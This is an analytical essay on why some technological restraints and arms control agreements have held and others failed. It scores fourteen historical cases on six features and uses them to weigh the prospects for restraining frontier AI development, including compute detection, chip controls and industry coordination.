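The rules for submarines were almost impossible to obey. A warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and get the merchant crew to safety, but a submarine was easy to ram or shell once it surfaced, and it had no room for another crew. States nevertheless reaffirmed the rules in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow them. Britain then armed its merchant ships, which also radioed submarines' positions, and within weeks Germany was making exceptions. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

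Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. Britain proposed one at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France and other countries refused. Their refusal is a problem for the advice to keep rules simple, because it suggests that states may accept simple bans mainly on weapons they can do without. If so, the low value of the weapons, rather than the simplicity of the rules, explains much of the success.

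### What the table of 44 attempts shows

The paper's summary table covers 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. By its ratings, 26 were successful or mostly successful, 3 had some success, 6 were short-lived or later collapsed, and 6 failed. The outcome of the other 3 is unknown. The 26 successes make up 63 per cent of the 41 attempts with a known outcome.

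The table somewhat supports the idea that clear bans work better than complicated rules. Nine of the thirteen bans on using a weapon succeeded, excluding unknown cases, while none of the three attempts to regulate how armies used a weapon clearly succeeded. But three cases are very few, and the table does not rate each weapon's military value, so it cannot show whether low value explains the difference.

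The overall success rate is also hard to interpret. Eight of the 44 entries concern poison, gas or germs, and the later bans built on the earlier ones, so they are not independent cases. Other entries are bans on weapons on the moon, in Antarctica and on the seabed, where few states had much reason to put them. Three entries are unspoken restraints, and all three are successes. People rarely notice unspoken restraints that fail, so one would expect this result even if most of them did.

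One of the 26 successes is Japan's supposed renunciation of guns, which the appendix calls "one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever". The appendix relies on Noel Perrin's disputed account, treats the shogunate's orders as the country's whole output, and omits Sakai's much larger production and the guns in the villages. It also notes that Japan never outlawed guns and had no battles to use them in. By the paper's own reasoning, the shogunate therefore had little to lose militarily by restricting guns.

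The appendix has a more useful case from England. In 1523 Henry VIII barred anyone with an income below £100 a year from owning a gun. Twenty years later, at war with France, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one. Henry resembles one of Jared Diamond's unnamed princes, except that he had wanted to keep guns from commoners rather than give them up altogether.

Without Japan, the table has 25 successes in 40 cases, so the success rate hardly changes. But Japan is the only success said to have lasted 250 years, so the table loses its most impressive example of how long states can go without a valuable weapon.

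Some of the 2022 ratings already need revising. Scharre and Lamberth rated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines as generally successful, though they noted that Finland had talked of leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left.

### When inspection is a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states so often refuse to let in more inspectors to catch cheating. In its model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can respond by attacking or by arming too. An agreement would spare both states the expense of arming or fighting. But it works only if B expects any cheating to be caught and inspections don't reveal so much about B's weaknesses that A would do better to attack.

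Leaving out a discount for delay, the first condition is that B will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, G is B's gain from success, and k is the programme's cost. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, and τ is the chance that A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. A always detects a programme once it succeeds.

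In an invented example, λ is 0.2, G is 35, k is 1 and S is 10. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 35 − 1 = 6 to B, so deterring B takes at least a 60 per cent chance of losing the 10. The 20 per cent chance that the programme succeeds accounts for 20 percentage points of that, and A must supply the other 40 by detecting half of the programmes that have not succeeded. B has to let inspectors in unless A can do this with spies and satellites. But if detecting more than 40 per cent of these unsuccessful programmes would also show A how to attack successfully, no agreement is possible, although both states would gain from one.

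In the model, if inspections revealed only cheating, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat, because B could safely accept stricter inspections.

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of hiding Iraq's weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

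Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how little war material Britain had in stock.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. The Americans had devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left a missile factory, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

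This is good evidence that fear of exposure can block an agreement, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. Although the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, that figure does not measure how much spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

### Which technologies are hard to police

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that this problem depends on two features of a technology. The first is *distinguishability*, how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons. The second is *integration*, how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's military and civilian activity. The deeper it is, the more other secrets an inspector is likely to see. Vaynman and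 Volpe expect agreements to be hardest when a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, because states then need intrusive inspections but can't safely allow them.

They tested this on 24 military technologies. Some changed so much over time that they counted them twice, which gave 29 episodes.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | 2 episodes: early space technology and later long-range rockets. Agreements on both | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements on 3 |
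| High integration | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Limits on all, though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and later space technology. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Distinguishability fits the pattern very well. States limited all 18 of the technologies that were easy to distinguish and only 4 of the 11 that were not. The evidence for integration is weaker because it rests on the difference between agreements on 3 of 6 technologies and on 1 of 5. One more agreement in the second group would remove most of that difference.

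The archival evidence for integration is stronger. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the necessary inspections could reveal too much about other American activities in space.

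### Agreements with no oversight

At a two-day research event held by Uppsala University in April 2026, Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements into four levels of oversight: independent verification, unchecked reports by the states themselves, consultation only, and none. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

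The paper concludes that agreements without enforcement are especially fragile. Its figures don't establish this, since a treaty may lack inspectors simply because nobody needs them. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, yet it restrained battleship building for more than a decade. New START and the 1987 missile treaty have both ended despite having inspections, which can reveal cheating but can't make a state want to stay in a treaty.

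### How selection distorts the record

Whether a restraint counts as a success depends heavily on who is judging. Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful despite the vast Soviet programme, while Vaynman and Volpe consider it a flawed agreement that supports their theory. Vaynman and Volpe treat anti-satellite weapons as a failure because the talks failed, but Scharre and Lamberth list them as a success because neither superpower deployed them widely. The two pairs also judge submarines differently. One counts treaties limiting their size and number, and the other considers whether navies followed the rules in war.

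Researchers draw opposite lessons from landmines. Scharre and Lamberth argue that rules on where armies could lay them failed and that a complete ban did better. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, takes the 1996 rules on landmines as evidence that regulation would work better than a ban.

A more serious problem is that states mostly sign agreements they expect to work. Suppose they consider 100 agreements, 30 of them easy to keep and 70 hard. They sign 20 of the easy ones, of which 18 hold, and 5 of the hard ones, of which 1 holds. Overall, 19 of the 25 signed agreements hold, or 76 per cent. Anyone who applied that figure to a new, hard agreement would greatly overestimate its chance of success, because only 20 per cent of the signed hard agreements hold.

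In Coe and Vaynman's model, states make agreements only where monitoring is easy or safe, which would produce this kind of selection. Vaynman and Volpe partly avoid the problem by starting from a list of technologies instead of a list of treaties. They also leave out components such as semiconductors, which states had little reason to limit, because including them would have made the theory look better supported than it was.

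But all of these researchers already knew how the cases had turned out. Jane Vaynman's two studies give different explanations for why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in 1972 but not in 1964. The earlier study credits better satellites. The later one argues that military missiles had become easier to tell from space rockets, largely because the Soviet Union had moved them into underground silos. It cites American intelligence reports from 1962 and 1971, so the change was not invented afterwards. Both explanations could be right, but a single success can't show which mattered more. A better test would score a set of weapons before negotiations begin and then wait for the results, but none of these studies does that.

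### Nuclear weapons as the hard case

Nuclear weapons are extremely valuable to the states that have them, yet most states do not have them. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, but there are now nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five states keep their weapons. Its other members promised not to acquire any, in return for access to nuclear power and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea is the only member to have left.

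The forecast may have been too high, so the abandoned programmes that Matthijs Maas counted are better evidence. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them. But it joined the treaty only afterwards, in 1991, when the war on its border was over and white rule was ending. South Korea stopped in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, the ally that protected it.

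Scharre and Lamberth also include Syria and Iran among the countries whose nuclear ambitions the treaty is credited with reversing or containing. But Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the damage from those attacks doesn't count as restraint by Syria or Iran.

Vaynman and Volpe explain why so many states accepted nuclear inspections. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so satellite images can't show which purpose it serves. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear secrets, but they raised no wider military concern. They also thought inspections would reassure Moscow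 that West Germany was not building a bomb.

| Test | Blinding lasers | Poison gas, 1939–45 | Submarine attacks without warning | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Passes: protocol of 1995 | Passes: Geneva Protocol of 1925 | Passes: treaties of 1930 and 1936 | Passes: treaty in force since 1970 |
| Behaviour | Passes | Mostly passes, but Japan used gas in China | Fails | Mostly passes |
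| Temptation | Low, because dazzlers are legal | Modest | Strong | Strong for a threatened state with no nuclear ally |
| Cause | Unclear | Fear of retaliation more than the treaty | No lasting restraint to explain | Mixed: the treaty, alliances, pressure and the difficulty of building a bomb |
| Duration | No known use in war by 2022 | The whole war, though Iraq and Syria later used gas | Weeks in 1939 | 56 years, with one withdrawal |

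Non-proliferation is the only one of the four that has lasted for decades despite strong temptation. But the most powerful states were willing to enforce it partly because it let them keep their own weapons.

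## The examples and AI scored on the same features

Of the fourteen restraints in the table below, only two held against a strong temptation. Germany closed reactors that were cheap to run, and most countries have gone without nuclear weapons. The other twelve either failed or concerned things people could fairly easily do without.

The table leaves out the Ottoman printing ban and the English Act against sawmills because nobody has shown that either existed. It also leaves out Britain's export laws, which were not restraint, and the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which was meant to be short. It omits cases such as blinding lasers, geoengineering and challenge trials, where the people holding back gave up little or an unknown amount. People gave up little by holding back from human cloning too, but the table includes it because it is one of the standard examples.

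A technology has a good substitute if people could get most of the benefit another way at a similar cost. An enforcer is strong if it could prevent or punish most breaches. The losers are those who gave up the benefit, which for a treaty means the states that signed it. An asterisk marks the 20 of 84 scores that a reasonable reader could reverse.

| Restraint | Strong temptation | Outside rival | Breaches easy to detect | Good substitute | Strong enforcer | Losers could resist | Outcome | How long it held |
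|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows, 1139 | Yes | No* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Failed | Never clearly held |
| Ming state voyages | No* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* | Held | 209 years |
| Ming sea ban | Yes | Yes* | No* | No | No* | Yes | Failed | About 60 of 196 years |
| Gig mill Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Mostly failed | 257 years in law, far less in practice |
| Threshing machines after 1830 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes | Probably held | Possibly decades |
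| Tokugawa gun-making | No | No | No* | Yes | Yes | No | Partly held | About 250 years, tightest for 80 |
| American biological weapons | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Held | 57 years so far |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes* | No* | No | Yes* | No | Yes | Failed | Never held |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Held | About 29 years so far |
| Heritable gene editing | No* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No* | Held, with one breach | About 14 years so far |
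| German reactors | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Held | 15 years so far |
| Poison gas, 1939–45 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Mostly held | The whole war |
| Submarine attacks without warning | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Failed | Weeks |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | No* | Mostly held | 56 years so far |

### Features that go with success

All nine restraints that held, at least in part, had a good substitute, and four of the five that failed had none. The exception is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which gets a "yes" because the Soviet Union, like the United States, had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Changing that score to "no" would make substitutes a perfect predictor, but the main reason to change it is that the Soviet Union broke the ban, which is the outcome the feature is supposed to predict. Non-proliferation gets a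 "yes" because many states could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, though states without one had no real substitute.

The strength of the temptation predicts whether a restraint held nearly as well as the availability of a substitute does. All seven restraints with a weak temptation held, compared with two of the seven with a strong one. Non-proliferation is one of those two, but its score is doubtful because many members of the treaty may never have wanted a bomb. Rescoring it as weak would leave Germany as the only success against a strong temptation. The Soviet score is also doubtful, because the best evidence that Soviet leaders badly wanted biological weapons is that they built them. The Ming voyages are scored as a weak temptation because the officials who ended them gained by doing so, though several emperors were more tempted to continue. Gene editing is scored as weak only because nobody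 can yet supply enhanced babies. A good substitute also makes the original technology less tempting, so the results for temptation and substitutes are not fully independent.

A strong enforcer was present in eight cases, and restraint held in all of them. Of the six cases without one, restraint held only for threshing machines, and both the enforcer score and the outcome of that case are debatable. The rioters score as weak enforcers because they had no legal authority and the government was hanging some of them, but a farmer who had seen a neighbour's barn burn might have considered them strong. There is also little evidence that the machines stayed away for long. Changing either the enforcer score or the outcome would make this feature a perfect predictor.

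Rescoring the sea ban would do the opposite. The Ming court was one of the most powerful governments in the world, and it scores as a weak enforcer only because its own coastal officials helped the smugglers. If it counts as strong, a strong enforcer has failed at least once. The score for poison gas is also arguable, since no authority enforced the ban and countries held back because their enemies could retaliate.

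Where the losers could not resist, all six restraints held, compared with three of eight where they could. Four of these scores are arguable:

- Ming emperors restarted the voyages twice, but none managed it after 1435.
- Companies that want to edit embryos can look abroad, though they can't legally run trials at home.
- Most states can't withstand pressure from the great powers over nuclear weapons, but North Korea did.
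- Germany's power companies and their customers could lobby and vote, but they did not save the reactors.

Reversing the first three would leave only three cases without resistance. Restraint held in all three of those cases and in six of the other eleven, so the pattern would remain but look much weaker.

### Features that do not

Jared Diamond's theory predicts that outside rivals will break a restraint. In the table, restraints held in five of the seven cases with a rival and in four of the seven without one. This doesn't refute Diamond, because in four of the five cases where a restraint held despite a rival, the temptation was weak and the rival had little to gain.

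The result is also very sensitive to individual scores. The sea ban scores "yes" because foreign merchants could trade freely, but their trade did not threaten the Ming state. If that score becomes "no", five of the six restraints with a rival held, compared with four of the eight without one, which would make it look as though rivals helped. Other scores are no more certain. Muslim armies were free to use crossbows, but the canon let Christians shoot back at them. The United States had given up its biological weapons, but Soviet officials thought it was cheating. France kept its reactors, but this made it easier for Germany to buy electricity.

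Japan is better evidence for Diamond's argument because we can compare the same country at different times. Its rulers made do with matchlocks while no rival was within reach, and began to rearm within two years of Commodore Perry's arrival.

Ease of detection doesn't distinguish the restraints that held from those that didn't, either. Five of the eight restraints with easily detected breaches held, as did four of the other six. In the doubtful cases, whether breaches were easy to detect depends on who was looking. Villagers on the Chinese coast could see smuggling that the court could not. The shogunate could watch the main gunsmithing towns but missed the secret works at Sendai. The "yes" for nuclear weapons depends on inspectors.

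Detection should matter most when one state's restraint depends on another's, and only four rows cover agreements between states. Breaches were easy to detect in three of these, two of which held. The fourth, where breaches were hard to detect, failed. Arms control researchers would expect this pattern, but four cases are too few to establish it.

### Why the table can't establish a predictor

Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways. The fourteen cases fill only eleven of these combinations and leave 53 empty, because crossbows and submarines have identical scores, and American biological weapons, cloning and gene editing share a different set.

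A complete rule specifies whether restraint holds or fails for each of the 64 combinations. The cases in the table cover eleven of these and leave 53 open, so 2⁵³ different rules, about nine quadrillion, fit every case. Most of them are absurd, and it is reasonable to prefer a simple rule, but simple rules can also give conflicting predictions. "Restraint holds if there is a good substitute" and "restraint holds if the enforcer is strong" are each right in 13 of the 14 cases. For a technology with a strong enforcer and no good substitute, the first rule predicts failure and the second predicts success, and none of the fourteen cases has that combination.

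More cases of the same kind would not fix this. Like the lists of arms control agreements, these cases are not a random sample or fully independent, so nine successes out of fourteen cannot be treated as a success rate. Hindsight is a problem here too, because it is easy to call an enforcer weak after it has lost.

### AI's temptation and its rivals

Matthijs Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog in August 2022, named three conditions that seem to have helped people hold back from a technology on their own: its development was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way; a single institution effectively owned it; or the public disliked it. He judged all three to be absent or weaker for AI.

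His point about profit is much stronger now than when he made it, three months before ChatGPT launched. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI serves around a billion people and has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that its competitor Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in a leaked share prospectus, where it also warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The temptation is strong, and companies of this size can resist a restraint that would cost them money.

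AI also has no single owner who could end the work by changing its mind, as the Ming court did with its voyages. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks five leading American developers, and several Chinese companies are close behind. Public aversion to AI is harder to judge, but far more people use AI products than have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

The gap between "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models roughly shows how close rivals are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap varies with the task. Barry puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, while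 Mozilla, which promotes open models, puts the general gap at about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, because Raschka could compare only public models and the companies may have had better ones in private. They also measure how fast followers reach a point that others have already passed, which is weak evidence of how fast they would go if the leaders stopped. But a downloaded model is a working copy, so anyone with enough chips can run Kimi, whereas Joseph Hague could not assemble his smuggled spinning mule. According to Mozilla, the American government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

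AI gets a "no" for substitutes, though this is debatable. If governments banned only models more capable than today's, people could keep using the ones they have, as Japanese farmers kept their old guns. But a company or army whose competitor had a better model would find the old one a poor substitute.

### What outsiders can see

Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that sites drawing more than 10 megawatts can be reliably found by satellite. That is enough power to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for AI computing. Smaller sites look much like other buildings. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

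Tracing chips through sales records works better. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners, so some could be at hidden sites.

Detection will become harder as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site in three years would do the work of about 41,000 H100s, and satellites would still struggle to find sites smaller than 10 megawatts. A state could perhaps power a larger hidden site off the grid, since 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

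Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what it is being used for. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence work and the armed forces. An inspector checking a training run could therefore learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI is hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and states agreed on limits for only one of the five technologies in that group. Monitoring training is also not enough, because a model can gain new abilities when it uses more computing power on each answer. AI therefore scores "yes" on detection for large training sites and "no" for much else.

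### Who could enforce a limit

A government that wanted to limit AI would have unusually good means to do it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so a government could stop them by ordering a few suppliers to cut them off.

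The United States already uses this control, but against China. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far too few for a satellite to find, so enforcement must rely on what companies know about their customers. The rule applies worldwide, and data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026), the export control bureau that issued the rule, says it aims to stop companies getting round existing limits by renting chips in third countries.

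This is denial, like Britain's ban on exporting machines, and it doesn't limit what American companies build. The policy has also wavered, much as Britain's did. In January 2026 the same bureau had made it easier to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, by considering applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

At home, the government has mostly asked companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws, but it doesn't count as technological restraint because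 it is a promise to develop AI with more checks, not to develop less of it.

Companies could try to agree on a slower pace, as biologists did in 1974, but they face a legal risk that the biologists did not. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for one.

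No court had upheld the claim when the plaintiffs filed it, and public statements of support are not evidence that anyone has slowed down. But the suit shows that the companies are in an awkward position, because the option with the least legal risk is the one they find hardest. Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone. Yet in July, senior staff from several of the leading developers had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

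### The closest matches

AI in late 2026 scores as having a strong temptation, outside rivals, no good substitute, no strong enforcer so far, and losers who can resist. If large training sites make it easy to detect, its scores match those of the gig mill Act, a Tudor cloth law. If not, they match those of the Ming sea ban. Both restraints failed, but the possible match between AI and a cloth law also suggests that six yes-or-no answers leave out a lot.

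If the American and Chinese governments decided to use their power over chips and companies, AI would have a strong enforcer but still no good substitute. No example in the table has this combination, and the two simple rules give conflicting results for it.

Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI, though only a partial one. States want them badly, rivals have them, and making them takes large plants that inspectors can visit. But they have no mass consumer market, and the most powerful states enforced the limits on others while keeping their own arsenals. American chip controls on China follow that pattern, whereas a general halt to more advanced AI would require the leading country to restrain itself. The United States did restrain itself when Nixon gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union was free to continue, but he thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal.

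The table has no example of a leading power holding off for long on something it badly wanted while a rival remained free to build it. It also has no example of restraint on a technology that people could copy by downloading a file.
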